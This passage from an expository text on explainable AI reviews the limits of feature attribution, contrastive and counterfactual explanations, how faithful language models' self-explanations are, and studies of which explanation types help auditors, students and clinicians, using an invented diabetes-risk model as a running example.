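Some attributions hardly depend on the model they are meant to explain. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network, were the best-known case. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers and drew the maps again. Some popular methods produced almost the same maps, although the networks could no longer recognize anything. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes et al., 2022) cites the finding that such maps can closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any trained model. If the map outlines a bird, a viewer can easily believe that it shows how the network recognized the bird.

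Researchers often judged explanations by looking at a few. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced explainer methods. One in three offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a handful of convincing pictures, and one in five tested the explanations with users.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the reference output. It is linear if, when a model merely adds up separate effects, each feature's contribution depends only on its own effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up a network's gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

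Two invented models that use only glucose illustrate the problem. In the first, the score rises by 0.04 per unit from 0 at a glucose of 100. In the second, it rises from 0 at 100 by 0.08 per unit to 2.40 at 130, then falls by 0.08 per unit. Both scores are 1.60 at 140, so with a reference of 100, glucose has a contribution of 1.60 in both models. If the patient's glucose falls slightly from 140, the first model's score goes down and the second's goes up, but nobody could tell which will happen from the contribution alone.

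Bilodeau and colleagues showed that such pairs exist for any model family flexible enough to include typical neural networks. Suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide whether a model's output rises or falls with a feature. Their chance of recognizing a rising model and their chance of recognizing a falling one, each taken for the hardest model of its kind to recognize, add up to at most 1, which tossing a coin already achieves. Linear models such as the clinic's formula are not flexible enough for the theorem to apply, and their attributions give the right answer.

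Trained networks may not behave as badly in practice as a worst-case theorem allows, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They tested how well attributions predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether small changes to the feature would affect the output at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and two gradient-based methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on the images.

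They propose changing the feature and running the model again instead. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to tell whether a fairly smooth model responds to a ten-pixel watermark, with more than 90 per cent sensitivity and no false alarms. This is a lot of computation for one question, but the answer comes from the model's behaviour rather than a summary of it.

Ranking features is also harder when two of them carry nearly the same information. Suppose the clinic also measured waist size, which mostly rises and falls with BMI. One fitted formula might put most of the weight on BMI and another most of it on waist size, and both could predict diabetes equally well. A ranking that is faithful to each formula changes when the statistician refits the model, while a ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of the formulas. Declaring a tie leaves the two features unranked.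 *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (putting all the features in order) in this situation. The proof is four lines long and has been verified by the proof checker Lean. Different explainer methods can also disagree about a single fitted model.

### Whether readers can predict a model

Newer experiments apply the prediction test directly, mostly to explanations in words. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer to it. The volunteers then predicted GPT-4's answer to a related question, for example one about a sports car instead of a car, both without and with GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. The explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy only from 61.4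 to 63.4 per cent. With so few volunteers, the gain in accuracy may be due to chance.

The volunteers' comments suggest that explanations helped when they included a criterion that also applied to the new question. In other cases, a plausible detail misled the volunteers. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

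Other studies use language models as readers, which allows much larger comparisons. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth explained the answers of three small models to questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows how much more often GPT-5-mini predicted the answer exactly when it had the explanation.

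| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The word with the highest attribution | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| The sentence with the highest attribution | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| An attribution rewritten in fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Reasons the model gave after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The model's chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |

Fluent prose was much less useful than a plain template that quoted the sentence. A chain of thought from Llama raised accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama's own answers, but also by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models' answers. Most of what GPT-5-mini learned from the chains of thought was therefore about the passage and the questions rather than the particular model.

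Poché and colleagues found only small gains from concepts, attributions and written reasons, and one of their four readers did not fit even that pattern. The gains were clearest on difficult tasks, such as telling anger from annoyance, where knowing the task helped less. They also replaced the category names with labels such as "Class_1" so that readers could not just do the task themselves, but then the best explanation was one that only revealed which category each label stood for. They recommend including more of the model's errors in the test, because errors reveal what is peculiar to the model.

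*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested language models' explanations of their own unusual behaviour and mistakes. The models' ordinary explanations did not help any of the five reader models. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weak readers but made strong ones less accurate, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. Mayne and colleagues had earlier obtained a better result with decisions based on tables of data, where an explanation can go wrong in fewer ways.

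Results from machine readers may not apply to people. In the study with 28 volunteers, a language model made the same predictions as the volunteers only about 60 per cent of the time.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

The rise in the volunteers' confidence fits a well-known bias called the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand a complex system in more detail than they do. Rozenblit and Keil, who named it, asked people to rate how well they understood things such as crossbows and tides, and then to explain how these work. People lowered their ratings after trying to explain. One cause of the illusion is that people who can name a system's parts easily assume they also know how the parts work together.

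Feature attribution seems likely to encourage this, because it gives a number for each part but doesn't show how the parts interact. Chromik and colleagues tested this with the loan model. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests in which colours showed the SHAP value of each feature. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7, then wrote down how they thought the model worked, predicted its output in eight new questions and saw their results, giving a new rating after each stage. A moderator supervised 40 participants, and another 107 took part online.

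The online participants rated themselves 4.33 on average after seeing only the model's predictions, 4.75 after using the SHAP table, and 3.64 after seeing their test results. Over the whole procedure, 72 per cent of the online group and 63 per cent of the supervised group lowered their ratings. The supervised group answered an average of 2.85 of the eight questions correctly and the online group 2.66, while guessing would have averaged 1.86.

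Participants had therefore learned something, but the study had no comparison group without SHAP values, so some of that knowledge may have come from the predictions alone or from common sense about loans. Their ratings did not reflect how little they knew. Answering the eight questions did not significantly lower the ratings in either group, but seeing the correct answers did. Kaur and co-workers found that experts such as data scientists and engineers also took visual explanations at face value.

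### Simplified pictures with stated limits

An intuition can be useful even though it is incomplete. Räz (2024) points out in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* that a full account of one output would include the model, its training data and the entire training process. That account would be accurate, but nobody could take it in, so an explanation has to omit some facts or deliberately distort them. A simplified explanation misleads readers who do not know where it departs from the full account, but listing every departure would again give them too much to take in. Räz suggests having an expert explain the differences that matter for the reader's purpose, which takes more work than giving everyone the same simplified explanation.

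Rudin also objects that approximate explanations are partly false, and argues for readable models on that basis. Räz too prefers a readable model when it performs as well as an opaque one, and recent results suggest that this is often possible for tabular data. But nobody has a readable model of comparable quality for language or images.

Two sentences would be enough for the clinic: "For most patients, glucose matters most, then BMI, then age. Do not rely on this for patients over 80, because age alone adds more than 1.20 to their scores." The second sentence would keep a physician from making the mistake about the 90-year-old patient. It was easy to write because anyone can read the formula. The developers of a neural network often don't know where their simplified description of it fails, so they have to test the description on new cases, especially ones the model gets wrong, before they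 can state its limits.

Intuitions work best where someone will soon check them. A physician who is new to the model can start with a rough idea and correct it after each surprising flag. A developer who sees that an attribution highlights the watermark on an X-ray can remove the watermark and run the model again, so a false lead wastes only a few minutes. In a class, students can predict the model's output before the teacher reveals it, which improves their idea of the model and shows them how much they had overestimated their understanding. Intuitions are much less suitable for finding out what the model will do with a particular patient, since the clinic can simply enter the patient's measurements and run the model.

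## Contrastive explanations

A contrastive explanation compares a fact, which is what happened, with a foil, which is the alternative the questioner has in mind. If the physician at the invented clinic asks why the model flagged patient A rather than patient B, the fact is the flag on patient A and the foil is a flag on patient B.

People who ask why something happened often leave the foil unstated. When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he answered, "because that's where the money is". *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) points out that this explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, whereas the questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leaving them alone.

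Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reports a scheme by Van Bouwel and Weber with three kinds of contrast. At the clinic they would be:

- a contrast between outcomes for one patient ("Why did patient A get a flag rather than no flag?");
- a contrast between patients ("Why did patient A get a flag when patient B did not?");
- a contrast between times ("Why did patient A get a flag this year but not last year?").

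Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and concluded that people's why-questions are contrastive even when they don't state the foil. People tend to ask about events that surprise them, and the foil is what they expected instead. A physician who asks about patients A and B has probably noticed that both have a glucose of 140 and expected them to get the same result.

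### Lipton's difference condition

In 1990, the philosopher Peter Lipton proposed a test for answers to questions of the form "Why P rather than Q?" The answer must cite "a causal difference between P and not-Q" (quoted in Miller's *Contrastive Explanation*, 2018), meaning a cause of P that has no counterpart among the events that led to not-Q.

Here P is the flag on patient A, and not-Q is the absence of a flag on patient B. Patient A's glucose is a cause of P, but it fails the test because patient B has the same glucose. Patient A's BMI of 33 passes because patient B has no raised BMI. A different foil would reverse the answer. Suppose patient D has the same BMI and age as patient A but a glucose of 100, which gives a score of 0.94. Only glucose then explains why the model flagged patient A rather than patient D.

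Lipton also held that the fact and the foil need largely similar histories, so that the differences stand out. The clinic's two patients meet this condition because the model applied the same formula to the same three measurements for each. If the physician asked why the model flagged patient A when a bank's model refused someone a loan, the two cases would differ in too many ways to tell which differences to cite.

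A contrastive answer can leave out every cause that the fact and the foil share. Miller imagines a program that identifies arthropods in pictures. An explanation of why it labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider" can cite just the six legs, since spiders have eight. But flies also have six legs, so someone who expected "fly" would need a different answer, such as the number of eyes.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, measured how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones. BDI agents are programs that choose actions from explicit beliefs, goals and preferences. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the office kitchen. A full explanation lists six factors, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If the user asks why it fetched its own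 card rather than borrowing one, the explanation lists only that it had a card and prefers using its own. Winikoff also generated 1,000 random agents and compared the two kinds of explanation for their actions. Once full explanations had more than about ten factors, the typical contrastive explanation hardly grew.

### Why patient A and not patient B

The comparison of the two patients starts with the differences between their scores.

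| Measurement | Patient A | Patient B | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 140 | 140 | 0.00 |
| BMI | 33 | 25 | 0.64 |
| Age | 50 | 42 | 0.24 |
| Total score | 2.54 | 1.66 | 0.88 |

These differences are also patient A's Shapley values with patient B as the reference. Glucose made the largest contribution to patient A's score, 1.60 out of 2.54, but it explains none of the difference between the two patients' scores because it contributed just as much to patient B's.

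BMI and age both differ, so the physician can test them separately. If patient B had patient A's BMI, the score would be 1.66 + 0.64 = 2.30, and the model would flag patient B. If patient B had patient A's age instead, the score would be 1.66 + 0.24 = 1.90, which is still below the threshold. Likewise, patient A would lose the flag with patient B's BMI (1.90) but keep it with patient B's age (2.30). The best short answer is therefore that patient A's BMI is 33 and patient B's is 25.

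The tests do not always single out one difference. If the threshold were 2.4, giving patient B only patient A's BMI or only patient A's age would not get patient B flagged, but giving patient B both would. An answer that mentioned only BMI, the larger difference, would then be incomplete.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the output. Researchers often confuse it with a contrastive explanation, partly because some also call the foil a counterfactual. Miller distinguishes the foil, which is a different outcome, from the counterfactual in a causal claim, which is a situation where the cause is missing.

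The difference between contrastive and counterfactual explanations is clearest when there are more than two possible outcomes. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop et al., 2024) describes a clinician who had medication B in mind when the system recommended medication A. A contrastive explanation would be that B has the advantage of a short treatment, but A is less likely to interact with the patient's other drugs. A counterfactual explanation might be that the system would have recommended B if the patient took no other drugs. With only two outcomes, as Buçinca and colleagues note, the distinction is less clear, because any change that prevents one outcome also produces the other.

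Patient A's score is 0.54 above the threshold, so it has to fall by slightly more than that. If only one measurement changes, there are three ways to do this:

- Glucose has to be below 126.5, since 0.54 / 0.04 = 13.5.
- BMI has to be below 26.25, since 0.54 / 0.08 = 6.75.
- Age has to be below 32, since 0.54 / 0.03 = 18.

Nobody can act on the third. The second is possible but demanding, because a patient 1.70 metres tall would have to lose nearly 20 kilograms.

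For a more complicated model, a program has to search for such changes. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed the best-known method in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). In slightly simpler notation, it looks for the altered input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ:  λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the actual input, x′ is the altered input, f is the model's output function and y′ is the output the person wants. The squared term penalizes the difference between f(x′) and y′, the weight λ controls how much that penalty counts, and d is the distance between x′ and x. In practice, the program raises λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′, to find the input nearest to x that gives the wanted output.

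Distance needs a definition, because a unit of glucose and a year of age aren't comparable. Wachter and co-workers recommend dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which measures how much that feature typically varies in the data:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Suppose the MAD among the clinic's patients is 20 for glucose, 4 for BMI and 10 for age. Patient A's three changes then have distances of 13.5 / 20 = 0.68 for glucose, 6.75 / 4 = 1.69 for BMI and 18 / 10 = 1.80 for age, and the program would recommend lower glucose because that distance is the smallest. At a clinic whose patients all had similar glucose, with a MAD of 5, the same formula would give the same patient's glucose change a distance of 2.70, and the program would recommend a lower BMI instead.

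### Pertinent negatives

A result can depend on features that are absent. Dhurandhar and co-workers introduced the term "pertinent negative" in 2018 for a minimal set of absent features that would change the result if they were present. A pertinent positive is a minimal set of present features that is enough for the result. In their example, a patient has a cough, a cold and a fever but no chills or sputum. The first three symptoms fit both flu and pneumonia, but the absence of chills and sputum, the pertinent negatives, points to flu.

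Patient B also has a pertinent negative. A BMI of at least 29.25 would have added 0.34 to the score and led to a flag, so the absence of a high BMI is part of why patient B was not flagged. A list of contributions to patient B's score would not show this, because BMI contributed 0.00.

A pertinent negative is a counterfactual that only adds features, so someone has to decide what counts as absent. This is easy for symptoms, which a patient either has or doesn't. For a measurement, it requires a baseline, such as the BMI of 25 at which the clinic's formula adds nothing. The method could give a different answer with another baseline.

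### Which change to report

Patient A's three counterfactuals are all correct, and the changes they describe can be combined in endless ways. A glucose of 130 together with a BMI of 31, for example, would give a score of 1.98. Whoever designs the explanation can choose which counterfactuals to present, and may choose badly or selfishly. A lender could tell every rejected applicant to save more money, even when correcting an error in an applicant's file would have worked just as well.

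The usual solution is to show several diverse counterfactuals, which the DiCE method (Mothilal et al., 2020) generates automatically. People can then pick the one that suits them, although a long list makes the explanation less brief. The nearest counterfactual is not necessarily the most helpful. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) cites experiments in which Delaney and co-workers asked people to alter images that a model had misclassified. People made larger and more meaningful changes than the algorithms, which kept their changes as small as possible.

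A more serious objection is that a change in the model's input may not correspond to what changes in the patient. If patient A's glucose was 140 because of a recent meal, another test before breakfast might remove the flag without making the patient any healthier. Measurements also change together. If each unit of BMI patient A lost also lowered glucose by 1 milligram per decilitre, the score would fall by 0.12 per unit, and the flag would disappear below a BMI of 28.5, not 26.25. If losing the weight took two years, patient A's increased age would add 0.06 to the score, and the BMI would have to fall below 28. The clinic might also have refitted the formula by then.

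A program that looks for contrastive explanations can consider only things a person can change and account for how those things affect one another. Accounting for these effects requires knowledge of causes, which a model trained to predict diabetes doesn't contain. Whether a person can make a change matters less if they only want to understand or challenge a decision. A loan applicant can't become younger, but if a lower age would have changed the result, they might have grounds for a complaint.

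### Guessing the foil

A system can give a good contrastive explanation only if it has the right foil. Besch and Gerstenberg studied how people infer one. About 200 participants read 15 short scenarios. In one, Sally opens a window in a hot room. One group was told that someone had asked why she did it, and chose what the questioner meant from three options, such as why she opened the window rather than turning on the air conditioning. Three other groups judged what could happen next, which alternative was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead.

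The last of these judgements best predicted the foils people chose, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next. People therefore seem to work out the foil by looking back from the event. This is a problem for programs that use the closest other outcome as the foil.

Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same scenarios to four language models. Llama-3.1-70B agreed with the most common human choice of foil in 12 of the 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2 in 10. Two much smaller models agreed in 6 and 5, about as often as guessing would. Even GPT-5.2 would have answered the wrong question in a third of the scenarios, though newer models may do better.

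The simplest solution is for the user to state the foil. When the user doesn't, Winikoff's program finds every action the agent could have taken instead and includes any factor that helps explain the choice against at least one of them. This is safe, but it makes the explanation longer. Buçinca and colleagues tried another solution, which is to predict the foil from what people usually choose.

### Questions without a foil

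Räz accepts that contrasts are useful but denies that every explanation is contrastive. Someone who asks why a model gave them a result may want to know how the model works in general. If the model is as simple as the clinic's formula, describing the formula answers the question fully without a foil. Patient A might also ask which measurements the clinic entered. The answer would partly explain the flag, although the question contains no contrast and isn't a why-question.

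A fixed contrast can also hide what most needs explaining. For example, telling patient A that a glucose below 126.5 would have avoided the flag doesn't address whether the clinic should have used a different model, or no model.

A defender of Miller's view could reply that "why this model rather than another?" is itself a contrastive question. Räz agrees, but points out that people must first learn which model made the decision, and they learn that from an answer without a contrast. Van Bouwel and Weber also hold that some why-questions have no hidden foil, especially those asked out of curiosity. The objection seems right, and it is a reason to let users ask open questions as well. Contrasts are still needed, because a full description of a large neural network would be too complicated for anyone to understand.

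### Experiments with users

Researchers have compared contrastive explanations with other kinds since at least 2009, when Lim, Dey and Avrahami tested "why" and "why not" answers. One of the largest studies, by Buçinca and colleagues, was presented at the CHI conference in 2025. Participants chose the best of seven types of exercise for fictional people. For example, Natalie is 62, retired and not very active, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommends pilates. When it gives a one-sided explanation, it lists everything in favour of pilates. When it gives a contrastive explanation, it says that many people would choose resistance training, which may be better for building muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

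Buçinca and colleagues took the foil from a second model, which they had trained on other people's choices to predict the most likely mistake. The 628 participants in the analysis answered 5 questions alone, then 14 with one of five kinds of help, then another 5 alone. The table shows how many of the last 5 they answered correctly, adjusted for their score on the first 5.

| Help with the 14 questions | Correct answers afterwards |
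|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| One-sided explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% |
| Contrast with the participant's own choice | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted mistake | 47% |

The predicted mistake's 8-point advantage over the one-sided explanation was statistically significant, but its advantages over the random exercise and the participant's own choice were not, so the study doesn't establish how much the quality of the foil matters. Participants who saw a contrast only after making their own choice felt less competent and less free than those who saw it beforehand.

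Contrasts did not help people notice the AI's mistakes. The AI was right about 71 per cent of the time, and when it was wrong, participants followed it in 58 per cent of cases, whether they saw the one-sided explanation or the predicted foil. This may be partly due to the design, because whenever the AI was wrong, the foil was an even worse choice. The study measured what people had learned about exercise, not about the AI, and did so immediately afterwards. It is good evidence that contrasts can teach people a subject, at least in the short term, but not that they make a model easier to predict.

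Winikoff's experiment gave less consistent results. Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, and received a full explanation, a contrastive one or none. In the 104 analysed responses, people given contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than people given full ones. Median trust on a five-point scale was 3.5 versus 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone. Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people given full explanations were less sure that the system had acted correctly than people given none.

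When participants saw both kinds side by side, they preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, and had no clear preference in the rest. A badly chosen foil may explain one of these results. The robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation compared this with tossing it in the air. So it didn't mention that the pancake was ready to flip, which is probably what most people wanted to know.

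### Language models' counterfactuals about themselves

A user can ask a language model what would have changed its answer. The counterfactual it gives is easy to check by entering the altered input in a new conversation. It is valid if the answer changes as predicted.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues ran this check on seven models and six sets of questions. In one example, Llama-3.1-70B correctly calculated that a box of sweets weighed 16 pounds. They then asked the model to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25. It changed the first weight from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22, but it answered 26 when it solved the revised problem. On mathematics problems like this one, most models produced valid counterfactuals less than 10 per cent of the time. The rate rose considerably when the model's input still included the earlier conversation, with the target answer, so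 the check needs a new conversation.

A valid counterfactual can still be of little use, because a huge change is almost certain to alter the answer. For example, it would be true but unhelpful to explain patient A's flag by the fact that a 20-year-old with a glucose of 80 would not get one. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) therefore also measured how close each counterfactual was to the smallest change that would have altered the answer. They used questions with few possible inputs, such as whether someone of a given age and education earns more than $50,000. With 80 ages and 24 levels of education, they could ask a model about all 1,920 combinations and find the nearest one that changed its answer. They did the same for house prices and heart disease.

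| Instruction to the model | Valid counterfactuals (income questions) | Exactly the smallest change (all questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Give a counterfactual | 97.1% | 2.9% |
| Give the smallest change that works | 36.3% | 14.9% |

The figures are averages over seven models. Without the instruction to keep changes small, the models made much larger changes than necessary. When o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, had to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house allowed in 46 per cent of cases. With the instruction, the models usually changed too little to alter their answers.

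Mayne and colleagues ruled out two simple causes of the invalid counterfactuals. The models' answers were consistent enough to predict, since 91.4 per cent of Llama-3.3-70B's invalid counterfactuals for income remained invalid under all 50 rewordings of the question. The arithmetic was not too hard either, at least for o3, which always identified the closest of four options in a separate test. Thirty chains of thought from a version of DeepSeek-R1 suggested a more likely cause. The model wrote about the decision as if another model had made it, and never tried to predict its own answer. Telling it to do so raised validity only from 21.4 to 23.3 per cent.

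Larger models may be better at this. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models edit film reviews and pairs of sentences to change the models' own classifications. The share of successful edits rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear link with general ability, but they set a harder task. In a film review, replacing "terrible" with "great" may be enough, and nobody can calculate the smallest possible edit. Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to identify the decisive words before editing them. This made the explanations more plausible, because the edits were smaller and closer to the words that people had marked as important, but less faithful, because the edits changed the model's answer less often.

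A model's explanation of its own answer can be informative even if it gets the exact boundary wrong. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that reading a model's explanations made other language models 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points more accurate at predicting its answers. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. But someone who needs to know what would change a particular result can use a program that runs the model on altered inputs and reports only the alterations that change the result. This takes almost no time for the clinic's three measurements, but a page of text has far too many possible alterations to try them all, so the program might miss the smallest one that works.

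The same kind of check works for the reasons a model gives for rejecting an alternative. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked small open models to choose between candidates based on short profiles, name one they had ruled out, and say what its profile lacked. Llama-3.1-8B ruled out the film *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence about the death, the model switched to that film. Adding an irrelevant sentence in the same place didn't change the model's choice.

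Results over many such cases were mixed. For one group of three models choosing among four candidates, adding the missing fact changed the choice significantly more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. The difference was not significant for three other models, or for the first group when there were six candidates. About 32 per cent of the specific complaints were false, because the profile already contained the fact the model had called missing.

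## Which type helps which reader

To find out which type of explanation helps a reader more, researchers have to give different types to comparable people, because testing one type alone does not show whether another would have helped more. They have run such experiments since the time of expert systems.

### Auditors, students and insolvency professionals

Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, found that justifications changed auditors' beliefs about an expert system's conclusions more than reasoning traces or strategic explanations did. In the study, 20 practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated system that offered all three types, and the explanations made its advice more acceptable to them. Ye and Johnson expected the same in other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences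 and are hard to verify.

Those are also the fields where persuasion is most dangerous. An auditor who can't verify a conclusion can't tell whether a justification has changed their mind for the better, and measuring acceptance doesn't show this either.

*An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation* (Everett, 1994) reports a larger experiment in which 260 students matched products to manufacturing processes with the help of another simulated system. Facts helped the students clarify what the system meant, traces helped them reproduce its results, and justifications led them to accept its results. Students who received justifications also rated the system differently on qualities unrelated to reasons, such as how easy it was to use. A good rating for an explanation may therefore reflect general goodwill towards the system. Everett also found that needing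 even a single keystroke to open an explanation might affect whether people looked at it.

A later experiment used a working expert system instead of a simulation. Insolvency professionals, 64 of them partners or managers and 82 less senior, used it to make a complex judgement. The system could define its terms, explain how pieces of information were related while the user was entering them, and explain its recommendation afterwards. The less experienced participants made more use of the definitions and the explanations during data entry, while the experts preferred explanations of the recommendation and of procedures. This makes sense, because an account of the reasoning is little use to someone who doesn't know the terms.

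Participants followed the system's recommendation more often when explanations were available. Experts who read explanations of the recommendation were also more likely to follow it, so expertise did not make them immune to persuasion. They may have been right to follow it, but we can't tell from adherence alone.

### Preference, persuasion and decision quality

An experiment can measure which explanation people prefer, which one persuades them to accept a result, or which one improves their decisions. Suppose the invented clinic's model flags 100 patients, 70 of whom need a follow-up. Without explanations, the physician accepts 50 of the 70 correct flags and 10 of the 30 false alarms. With justifications, the physician accepts 60 correct flags and 20 false alarms.

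| | Flags accepted | False alarms rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without justifications | 60 | 20 | 50 + 20 = 70 |
| With justifications | 80 | 10 | 60 + 10 = 70 |

The justifications led the physician to accept 20 more flags but did not improve the decisions. The physician might still prefer to have them, and would then rate them as useful in a survey.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a choice to act on the system's output. One can change without the other. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used a language model to answer questions about research papers, both with an ordinary interface and with one that linked individual claims to evidence. They trusted the model less when they had the detailed links but did not rely on it significantly less. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a small change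 in reliance.

In 2009, Lim, Dey and Avrahami tested how well different explanations helped more than 200 people understand a context-aware system. They showed participants examples of the system's behaviour and compared "why", "why not", "how to" and "what if" explanations. "Why" explanations led to better understanding and more trust. Participants who received "why not" explanations understood the system less well, though they still performed adequately.

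This result is evidence against the view that the best answer to a why-question is always a contrast. A contrast may answer someone's question but teach them less about the system than a direct account would. Which type helps more also depends on the task. Winikoff cites an experiment by Omeiza and co-workers on self-driving vehicles. People who received contrastive explanations understood the vehicle's behaviour no better than people who received "why" explanations, but they were significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss. This makes sense because blame depends on what the driver or vehicle could have done instead.

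### What clinicians ask for

Studies of clinicians mostly measure their preferences. For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten intensive-care and emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto. The intensive-care clinicians imagined an alarm predicting an imminent cardiac arrest that they had not suspected. The emergency clinicians imagined a high-risk score for a patient who appeared well.

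Tonekaboni and colleagues found that clinicians wanted to know which measurements had led to a prediction, so that they could compare them with their own judgement. They also wanted to know how certain the model was and which changes over time had mattered. Examples of similar patients appealed to them for diagnosis, but not during an emergency. The same doctor could thus find different types of explanation useful at different times. The clinicians also saw explanations as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues, which requires medical reasons as well as an account of the model.

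*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) compared three types of explanation using a real neural network that predicts whether a hospital patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Thirty-nine nurses and physicians studied five synthetic patients. For each patient they saw, in random order, a feature attribution, a counterfactual explanation and a rule listing conditions sufficient for the prediction. They rated their agreement with statements about each explanation on a scale from −2 to +2. They also ranked the five signs of risk they considered most important, and could revise the ranking after each explanation.

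| Average result | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It increased my trust in the model" | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| "It increased my understanding of the model" | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| "I understood the explanation" | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes to the ranking | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Brown and colleagues recommend attribution as the main type in clinical systems, with the others as supplements. Their results are good evidence that the clinicians they studied liked attribution, but not that it would improve their decisions. An experienced clinician had confirmed beforehand that all five patients appeared to be at high risk, so the clinicians had no false alarms to catch. The ranking task also favoured attribution, because an attribution is a ranking of the patient's measurements.

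The ratings of understanding need particular caution. Brown and colleagues produced the attributions with Integrated Gradients, which performed close to random guessing in the tests by Bilodeau and colleagues. The models and data were different, but clinicians may well feel they understand a model without being able to predict it. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* similarly reports that, when the model recommended a different action from the one health professionals had chosen, feature-importance charts did not give 57 per cent of them a better critical understanding of why.

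Clinicians also differ in how much they want to read. In the study by Brown and colleagues, 30 of the 39 clinicians wanted an attribution to show only the few most important features, while those surveyed in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025) tended to prefer more information. The second group judged explanations such as highlighted words and similar patients, so the results may not conflict.

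Profession and role also matter. Physicians considered explanations more important after seeing them, whereas nurses' opinions did not change. Brown and colleagues suggest that nurses follow set protocols more often, so an explanation has less to influence. They cite earlier research by Barda and colleagues in which physicians wanted insight into a patient's condition and nurses wanted information they could act on directly.

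Clinical research and patient care may also call for different explanations. *Graph AI in Medicine* (2023) argues that researchers use explanations to discover new patterns in data, while clinicians need results that fit the patient and established medical knowledge. A surprising explanation could therefore help a researcher but give a clinician reason for doubt. There is little direct evidence for this difference beyond individual comments. In *Visual explanations for polyp detection* (2022), one doctor wanted explanations for research but not for clinical work, and another said there is no time to check an explanation during a colonoscopy. The first doctor's preference depended on the task, so knowing a reader's profession is not enough to choose an explanation for them.

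Less is known about which explanations help patients and other members of the public, because most medical studies recruit clinicians. *What Do End-Users Really Want?* (2022) asked potential users of a health app about three ways to receive explanations. More than half said that in daily life they would prefer to ask the app questions, though participants were about equally satisfied with all three. They considered every kind of question important except "why not". However, they rated the questions in the abstract, and someone whose app has just surprised them may rate them differently.

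### Sources and explanations from language models

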